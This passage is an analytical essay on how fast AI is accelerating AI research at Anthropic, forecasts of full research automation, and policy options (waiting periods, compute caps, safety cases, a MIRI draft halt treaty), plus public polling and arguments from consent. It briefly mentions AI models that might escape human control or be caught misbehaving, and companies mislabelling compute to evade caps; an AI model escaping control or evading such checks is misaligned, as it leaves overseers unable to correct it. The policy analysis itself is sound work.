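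AI could lead more of the research without speeding it up, so METR tried to measure the pace. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

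Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main published evidence is an index of AI capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

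A doubling is a bigger change than it may sound, because researchers have to work far more than twice as fast to achieve it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the company uses that power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve by more than twice the old rate to double progress overall. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
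2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that with the same chips, progress rises with the square root of labour. Getting two to three times the progress therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess is about ten times as much as without AI.

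Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to her guess, although she calls it very uncertain.

If research continues at double the old pace, two years of progress take one year, or less if each new model speeds up the work on the next. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

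Not everyone expects this. In June, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that AI-written code showed the technology was helpful, not that it had made "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). That was a fair criticism of Anthropic's evidence, which was mostly about how much code its engineers produced. METR's figures are better evidence because they measure what the models can do.

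After METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Simpler methods mostly give similar or later dates for full automation of AI research. Extrapolating from how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, while extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

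### The model and its results

The AI Futures Project's model calculates the pace of progress from inputs including computing power, the labour of human researchers and AI systems, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. As AI improves, it adds labour and taste, which speeds up the next improvement.

To estimate how good AI must become before it can replace a company's programmers, the group first used METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a person. By August, the group preferred to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, because it was unclear how long the tasks would need to be (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

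The group estimates how much each policy measure would delay two milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland published the following median estimates on 1 December 2026.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
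|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days (for "dangerous capabilities" in general) | No separate estimate |

The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every model improvement, however small. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's version would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use minor updates immediately and lose less time. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid improvement, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

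Each figure is the middle of a wide range, and the model has recently underestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

The group's forecasts have also moved by much more than the delays in the table. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had moved their forecast for when AI would replace programmers more than a year earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. By 9 December, his median was May 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). His median had moved about nineteen months earlier in less than four months, and a later revision could move it back again.

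The estimated delays could be more reliable than the dates, since an error that puts a milestone too early with a measure in place probably also puts it too early without the measure. But the delays and dates are not independent. The AI Futures Project expects a waiting period to cause a longer delay if AI's own research speeds up progress a lot. Someone who doubts this speedup should expect a shorter delay than the table shows, but would also have less reason to want a delay.

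### Why a delay to one stage is a smaller delay overall

Häggström estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would buy less than three months, which is close to the 84 days that six waits add up to. The model gives a delay of only about four weeks for the later milestone, because research continues during each wait.

Suppose that the newest model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and that a model two months older makes it 1.8 times as fast. Progress that would take a year with the newest model would take 12 × 2.0 ÷ 1.8, or about 13.3 months, with the older one. A two-month wait would therefore delay a year's progress by about six weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show why the delay depends on how much better the new model is at research.

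A waiting period slows research more as AI takes over more of the work, because the gap between two models then affects nearly all the research rather than only the part that AI helps with. These delays also add up from one generation to the next, so a waiting period delays white-collar automation by about twice as long as it delays the automation of AI research.

Delaying one pretraining run affects even less of the process. Researchers can keep experimenting and improving existing models, and chips reserved for the run can do other work. When the run starts, it can use any better methods they have found in the meantime. Six weeks of delay to this one stage appears to slow overall progress by less than a week, though Lifland thinks that two to three days is a slight underestimate. Anthropic used the time to fix security problems, which may well have been more valuable than the slowdown itself.

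### Waiting periods, compute caps or safety cases?

Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap on research computing to cause a one-year delay, more than twice the longest in the table, though their estimate is rougher.

A cap slows research immediately because researchers have fewer chips, while a waiting period slows it only a little at first, but more once AI does most of the research. In their post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, think caps are as good as waiting periods or slightly better, though they would ideally use both.

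Caps may work even better if AI research depends heavily on chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The model assumes that companies need chips to run experiments that lead to better methods, and that software improvements alone can't cause runaway progress. If this is wrong, AI could keep improving quickly on the chips companies already have.

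To enforce a cap, the Larsen and Dean proposal would have a company log every job on its chips, then use AI and human reviewers to separate capability research from everything else. The company might publish the totals every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. A company under pressure would be tempted to label capability research as something else, or to have another firm do it. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method could not withstand such pressure, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports using 15% of its computing power for capability research might really be using 21%.

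Some of the time gained could be lost when a cap ends. If companies keep buying chips during the cap, they can put them all into research afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if progress can largely catch up with where it would have been, and either the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it. Governments could prevent a sudden jump by raising the cap slowly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends adjustable limits because nobody knows when the most dangerous period will begin. A pause that ended before that period might add no time when it was most needed.

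A third option is to hold back each model until its developer makes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Amodei prefers something close to this. He would block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also prefers blocking the internal use of models, mostly on the basis of risk assessments, to moving computing power away from research. No one can say how much time this would buy, because an auditor could block a model indefinitely or approve it the same day, depending on how strict they were.

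The AI Futures Project used to be more favourable to this approach. In August it described limits based on outside assessments of risk as its best guess at the ideal system, because a company that had to argue for its models' safety would have a reason to withdraw one it caught misbehaving and to use designs whose reasoning people can read, even if they cost more.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) sets out the group's objections to relying on safety cases immediately. Nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous work could then continue with official approval. Blocking a model also does not prevent a rival from stealing the methods behind it, and may come too late. Westover would begin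 with blunter rules, such as a six-month waiting period or a limit on research computing, and develop better ways to assess risk in the meantime.

The group's ideal is much the same. In August it already thought risk assessments would need more preparation than caps, and it now expects the critical period to come sooner. If that forecast is right, Westover's sequence makes sense, because auditors can count chips and check a model's age now. If AI progresses more slowly, there is more reason to start with safety cases, since a fixed cap would use up years of slowdown on models that may pose little danger.

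### How the delays compare with legislation

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force forty months later, in August 2024. A two-month delay in AI development would cover a twentieth of that time. Courts can be slow too. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, ran for about three years before the government conceded a case.

California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would impose a compute cap and a waiting period from 1 April 2027. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it might, quite optimistically, buy a year or so. But the bill does not yet specify the level of the cap or the length of the waiting period. It also exempts models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, and companies might use those models to do the research instead. Independent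 checks on how companies divide their computing power would not start until 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

Federal rules would probably come later. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give government agencies six months to publish safety standards. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the standards would be due in July, two months after Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect even later, eighteen months after it passed. Kornbluh suggests writing default rules into the law that would apply if an agency missed its deadline.

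Outside evaluators also need time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, so even a 90-day wait would have ended before it came out. The review was part of a much larger investigation, and an evaluator already working inside a company could probably have reported sooner.

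The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down, although some measures might need Congress's approval. It expects US action alone to buy at most about a year before China catches up, and thinks international agreements could buy years or even decades.

### What the estimates leave out

The model estimates when AI will reach a milestone, but it cannot show whether anyone would use the extra months well. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year gained from their cap to negotiate a lasting agreement. The estimated delay would be the same if a company used that year to serve more customers instead.

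The model also cannot show that risk falls with time. In the earlier example of six steps, slowing down helped only if people used the time to make each step safer. Gan points out that moving computing power from capability research to safety research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives, but leaves the world exposed for longer to the dangers at each level.

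Two months may also be more useful to safety researchers than to voters. If AI lets safety researchers work ten times as fast, they could do as much thinking in two months as they used to do in twenty, although they would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Voters would get no such speed-up, and the next American federal elections are in November 2028. If Kokotajlo's median date is right, full automation of AI research would arrive in May 2028 even after a year's delay, six months before Americans could vote on what their government had done about it.

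## Who is entitled to decide, and what does the public want?

An election that comes six months too late is a problem only if voters were entitled to make the decision. Many advocates of a halt say they were, and that AI companies made it for them. This objection is separate from the fear that citizens will lose their leverage. It would stand even if everything turned out well, just as betting a neighbour's house without asking wrongs the neighbour even if the bet pays off.

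### The argument from consent

The argument has four steps:

1. A few companies are building AI that could do grave and perhaps irreversible harm to everyone.
2. People exposed to a danger of that size should have a say in whether anyone creates it.
3. They have not had one.
4. Until they do, development should not go ahead.

Few people in this dispute reject the first step, since the heads of the companies describe the danger themselves. The argument does not depend on a high estimate of the risk. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would be about the same as a 60-year-old American's chance of dying within a year, and no government would knowingly let a factory impose that risk on the surrounding town. The second and fourth steps are harder to defend.

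### Who should have a say?

Political theorists call the second step the all-affected principle. Warren (2017) explains the intuition behind it in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, which is that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because without one they are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can barely control. The principle competes with the more common view that a country's citizens should decide what happens there.

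Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) gives the widest version of the principle. It starts from the problem that a group can't settle by vote who belongs to it, because somebody must already have decided who may take part in that vote. Including everyone the decision affects is hard to do in practice, because who is affected can depend on the result. If Americans voted against allowing superintelligence, people in Kenya would carry on as before, but if they voted for it, Kenyans would face the same danger as everyone else, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until after the vote.

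Goodin therefore thinks the principle has to cover everyone whom a decision might affect, whatever its result. On most subjects this would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. Critics answer that such a wide principle is no longer useful for drawing boundaries between electorates, which was its purpose. Their objection is reasonable for local decisions, such as a parking scheme in Ohio. But the wide version fits superintelligence unusually well, because superintelligence might cause human extinction, which would affect everyone.

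Goodin knows that worldwide votes are impractical, and he considers two substitutes. A country could make only decisions that don't affect outsiders, or it could compensate the outsiders it harms. Neither would work here, because no country could keep the effects of a superintelligence within its borders, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The remaining ways to treat outsiders properly are to give them a say or not to endanger them.

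### Risks that nobody agreed to

A rule requiring everyone's consent to every risk would forbid driving, since each driver puts pedestrians in slight danger without asking them. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson instead starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but lets it give way when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving mostly passes this test because pedestrians also travel in cars, buses and ambulances, and traffic law limits the risks drivers may impose on them.

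Frontier AI does worse, because the danger runs mainly from a few companies to everybody else. It is also unclear who would benefit. *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, by a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence, argues that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the gains. New medicines have often reached most people eventually, as a defender of the companies could point out, but it took years of political pressure before HIV drugs reached most of the Africans who needed them. Governments have not yet decided how to share the wealth from AI.

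### Does it follow that development must halt?

If the public has had no say in AI development, that is a reason to ask people what they want, but it justifies halting development only if we also make an assumption about what should happen until they have been asked.

In most free countries, people may do whatever the law does not forbid, so companies could sell smartphones without a public vote. But a company needs permission before it can sell a medicine or start a nuclear reactor. The argument from consent is most convincing as a demand to treat frontier AI like a reactor, which would not require a long halt. The MONITOR Act would partly meet this demand by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would go further if it also covered training. If voters approved Amodei's plan in a referendum, that would meet the objection from consent without stopping any company.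 Anyone who still wanted a halt would need a different argument, that the plan was too dangerous.

A halt also affects people who have not agreed to it. A patient whose disease AI might have cured in 2032 has as strong a claim to a say as someone who fears extinction. Advocates of a halt reply that it can be lifted if it proves to be a mistake, whereas the consequences of mistakenly building superintelligence may be permanent. That is a good argument for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help a patient who dies before the halt is lifted.

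Elected governments could have stopped the companies and have so far chosen not to. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Since Americans elected him, this gives the companies some democratic permission, but only weak permission. AI was a minor issue in the 2024 election, and a government that declines to regulate a danger has not necessarily examined the danger and accepted it on the public's behalf.

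Even a clear American decision would leave out most of the people at risk, because Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. Fung and Gray, who edited a book on the all-affected principle, describe people whose interests a decision profoundly affects but who have no democratic way to influence it because they live outside the country making it. An American vote to continue AI development would expose people abroad to danger without their agreement; a vote to stop would avoid this, although they might lose some of the benefits.

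Future voters raise a similar problem. A child who is ten in December 2026 cannot vote in an American election until 2034, and the choice may have been made by then. Democracies usually accept this because later voters can reverse earlier decisions, which they could not do if AI permanently ended democratic control.

In a later article, *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argues that an ideal democracy could let everybody vote, but not on everything, because the logic of democracy itself sets some limits. A vote to abolish voting is an obvious candidate for exclusion. If superintelligence would permanently take power away from citizens, a majority may have no more right to approve it than to cancel all future elections. A law against superintelligence does not have this defect, since a later majority could repeal it.

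One objection is that present choices cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so the principle does not require anyone to consult them. Tännsjö argues this in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*. Many philosophers find it hard to accept, but it makes little difference to this argument because the ten-year-old is already alive.

The argument from consent is strongest against irreversible steps, and much weaker against a new model that its maker could withdraw next month. If nobody can tell in advance which steps are irreversible, people who take consent seriously have a reason to seek it early, but not to assume that the public will refuse.

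### The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". According to the institute's *prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, companies are pursuing a potentially dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". Tens of thousands of people had signed the statement by the end of the year.

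Both conditions have to hold, so scientists and the public would each have a veto. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still didn't want to live with it, the prohibition would stay. The public's veto addresses concerns about democratic control, since a perfectly safe system could still leave citizens with no power. The prohibition would also stay if the public wanted superintelligence but scientists thought it unsafe. Majorities couldn't accept a risk that scientists rejected, which is a real restriction on democracy, though many countries already impose it for drugs.

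Under this wording, governments could not lift the prohibition until both conditions were met, but the signers do not promise that it would end then.

The statement leaves hard questions about the second condition open. "Strong" could mean 55% or 80%, and the public could be American, or Chinese and American, or the whole world. Somebody would have to decide who asks, and how often. A government that wanted superintelligence could easily hold one vote after a good year and treat the result as permanent. The text probably had to be short to get so many different people to sign, but it would need a great deal added before it could serve as law.

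The statement concerns only superintelligence, so a signer can still want companies to release better models next year, as long as they stop short of building superintelligence.

### Should the companies set the pace?

If the public has not decided, the companies are deciding for now. Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, objects to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but thinks this doesn't help much because Amodei's commercial ambitions come first. When the September essay appeared, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, preparing to sell shares and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf writes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. He thinks that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise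 them whenever they got in its way.

Karpf's most specific criticism is of embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose large fines. Evaluators who are there by invitation have no such backing. Karpf also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and its rivals offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure sums. He argues that if evaluators earn that much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

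Karpf is right about pay, and nobody has answered him properly. He is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had already proposed letting the government block the release of dangerous models, and in November he asked for a law requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators. METR's record at Anthropic is mixed evidence of its independence. METR published its view that the company's July models might already have crossed a warning threshold, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's most useful evidence, and a company that admits an evaluator voluntarily can also end its access.

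Mistral, a French company that publishes its models for others to run and modify, similarly objects to a few larger rivals deciding in private what is safe for everyone else (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Its answer is to let the businesses that use its models choose the safety controls. That spreads the decision among more companies, but people harmed by a badly controlled model still have no part in it.

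Criticism of Anthropic became a campaign on 18 November, with the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI might escape human control and concentrate too much power in a few hands. It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The next day Anthropic began selling shares, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. They write that their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group in San Francisco, led the statement, and that more than 1,000 people have signed it. But the group's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published the same day as the statement, said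 only that the group had "joined" a coalition.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the statement's signers include Nobel and Turing prize winners; Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos and helped start a movement for developing AI as fast as possible; and Nate Soares, who wants nobody to build superintelligence. They can all agree that Anthropic should not decide for everyone else, but they would disagree about what should happen instead. The statement doesn't call for halting or slowing AI development, so signing it doesn't show support for either. Several signers also run AI companies and have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic.

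### What Americans tell pollsters

Most published polling is American, so we can learn little from it about the other 96% of the world. Several polls come from universities, research centres and news organisations with no obvious stake in the answer. They include Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, which Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Fox News has asked twice, as reported in Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, and Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

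Other polls come from people with more of a stake in the issue. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, covers a survey by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry spent money to defeat. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers polling on the bill to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI. The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence polled the public about their own text, and Mowshowitz gives the result in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

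| Published | Poll and sample | Question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2026 | Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos; 1,000 registered voters | Do you support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose | Opposition to superintelligence |
| 8 October 2026 | AP-NORC, in Labow; 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly | Unease about speed |
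| 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll; adults nationwide | Which of four options is closest to your view of what AI companies should do? | 47% slow down; 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slowing against a conditional halt |
| 30 September 2026 | The same poll | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Regulation |
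| 18 September 2026 | CBS News; Americans | Should AI development slow or stop? | Most want it to slow but not stop | Slowing against a halt |
| 16 September 2026 | Poll for Bores's organisation, in Gold; 1,502 registered voters | Is AI moving too fast? | Half say it is | Unease about speed |
| 10 September 2026 | Common Dreams; US voters | Do you back the Sanders–Casar bill? | 68% do | A conditional halt and a permanent ban together |
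| 28 May 2026 | Fox News, in Balara; registered voters | How urgent is it for the government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very | Regulation |
| February 2026 (fieldwork) | Pew Research Center; adults, 17–23 February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Unease about speed |
| 18 December 2025 | Fox News, in Balara; registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid | Caution in general |
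| October 2025 | The statement's organisers, in Mowshowitz | Do you agree with the prohibition? | 64% agree, 5% back the status quo | A conditional ban on superintelligence |

(The questions are shortened.)

Regulation has overwhelming support. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll is especially useful because the question mentioned a trade-off, and support for a policy often falls when people hear what they would have to give up. Fox News found much less agreement about who should regulate AI.

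Public belief that AI is moving too fast also looks solid. Pew and AP-NORC asked about it seven months apart and got almost the same figure, although 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, which suggests that some people have no firm view. But people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law about it.

Support for stopping is lower when people can also choose slowing down. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose to stop and 47% chose to slow down. The 30% may overstate support for the kind of halt MIRI wants, because the poll's halt would last only until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful AI, whereas MIRI's would last until there was wide agreement that alignment methods work. Some people who chose to stop might be satisfied with the sort of testing that Amodei proposes. On the other hand, some who chose to slow down might accept a halt if they thought slowing had failed.

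Polls that mention superintelligence find more opposition. Bryson Gillette defined it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and 58% of 1,000 respondents opposed companies building it. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a majority of the public probably is opposed. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's result, because a person can want ordinary AI to improve slowly and never want superintelligence at all.

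None of these polls isolates support for a permanent ban. People who oppose companies building superintelligence might let a government do it, or might change their minds if scientists said it was safe. The question about the Sanders–Casar bill comes closest, but it combines a ban with a pause, so someone who likes only one of them may still say yes.

Taken together, the answers don't match either side's position very well. Amodei can claim majority support for slowing down over stopping, and advocates of a ban on superintelligence can claim a majority for their goal. Advocates of an immediate halt to all frontier development are in a minority. If they also argue that the public must decide, they have to accept that the public might decide against them.

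### What people are worried about, and how much

The public's reasons are closer to the argument about jobs and power than to the argument about extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In September CBS News found that Americans were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about losing jobs to AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

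They also don't trust the people now in charge. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. They trust politicians only slightly more. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Voters who want AI to slow down may therefore not know whom to vote for.

Few voters seem to base their vote on AI. In the poll for Bores's organisation, it ranked last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. This result is more credible because Bores would presumably have preferred a higher ranking. The same poll found that voters in both parties wanted the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. That finding is less informative, because few people would choose billionaires over the public on any subject.

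The local votes on data centres in November 2026 are weak evidence that voters wanted to slow AI. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. But the opponents campaigned mainly on electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and someone can vote against a nearby data centre without minding if a company trains the same model in another state. Blocking enough data centres would slow AI even if voters didn't intend that.

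### A citizens' assembly for the world

Polls record what people think before they have heard much about a subject, and in elections people vote on AI together with many issues they care about more. A citizens' assembly is meant to avoid both problems. Organisers usually choose ordinary people by lottery, adjust the draw so that the members resemble the population, and give them weeks or months to question experts and argue with one another before they vote.

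*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposes an assembly for frontier AI. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the companies and of national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would slow down together if each could trust the others to do the same, and that this trust needs both verification and a witness whom every side believes. They want the assembly to be that witness, because evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

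A global assembly would answer the argument from consent better than any national law could. If seats followed population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 40 American and 170 Chinese members, and most of the rest would come from countries with no frontier AI companies. The nearest precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, which brought together 100 people for the Glasgow climate conference. Its organisers picked 100 places by lottery, weighted by population, found local groups there to recruit candidates, and then chose one person from each place.

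An assembly of 100 people is a rough guide to what the world thinks. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is about ten percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 could easily have gone the other way with different members. With 1,000 members it would be about three points, but translation and discussion would be much harder. People paid to influence the result could also target 1,000 known individuals more easily than eight billion. Members from China or other authoritarian countries might not feel free to vote against their government's position.

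A bigger difficulty is that an assembly's recommendations take effect only if governments act on them. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 the government held a referendum in which two-thirds voted to remove it. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. The Global Assembly could only publish a declaration, which governments were free to ignore. An assembly on AI would also depend on governments, since it would have no inspectors and no power to close a data centre. If its members voted for a halt, they would still have to persuade the US and Chinese governments to enforce it.

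## What would a full halt require, and how would it end?

If a citizens' assembly voted for a halt and the American and Chinese governments agreed to carry it out, the two governments would have to decide which computations to forbid, find the chips that could perform them, and respond to anyone who carried on. They would also need to know when to end the halt. The most detailed plan for this is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025, which has fifteen articles, each with a commentary.

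Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly every other country would eventually join. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections, keep the registers and adjust the limits, and either country could veto its actions.

### Limits on training

The limits are measured in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Training that used more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would be illegal. For training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to let inspectors examine their code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Anyone could do training that used fewer than 10²² operations without permission. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could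 train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10²⁴ because they did not expect models trained with less, using the methods of the time, to be dangerous, and because it left some room for those methods to improve. The limit was slightly below the amount used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ for its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 existing models were above the limit.

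Much of that room is probably gone by now. If the computation needed for a given capability has kept falling by a factor of three each year, 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 produce about as capable a model as 4.3 × 10²⁴ did in August 2025. That larger figure is more than DeepSeek used. To leave the same margin as in August 2025, the limit would have to be about 2.3 × 10²³. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately for thirty days, after which both governments would have to agree to keep it there.

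Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes much looser compute caps. He suggests limiting training to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit and a gap equal to more than six years of efficiency gains at the same rate. He wants to leave room for powerful tools and stop only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, whereas MIRI wants to stop general-purpose AI from improving at all. Aguirre would also limit how fast anyone may run a model, to 10²⁰ operations per second. MIRI's draft sets no such fixed limit, although a finished model could do a lot of work, including AI research, if its owner ran it fast enough.

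### Finding the chips

The draft measures computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Large data centres could stay where they were. People with small clusters would still own their chips, but might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, and would then have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips.

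The table gives the paper's estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the training limits and how soon governments could register those clusters.

| Size of cluster (in H100s) | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When governments could register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
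| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

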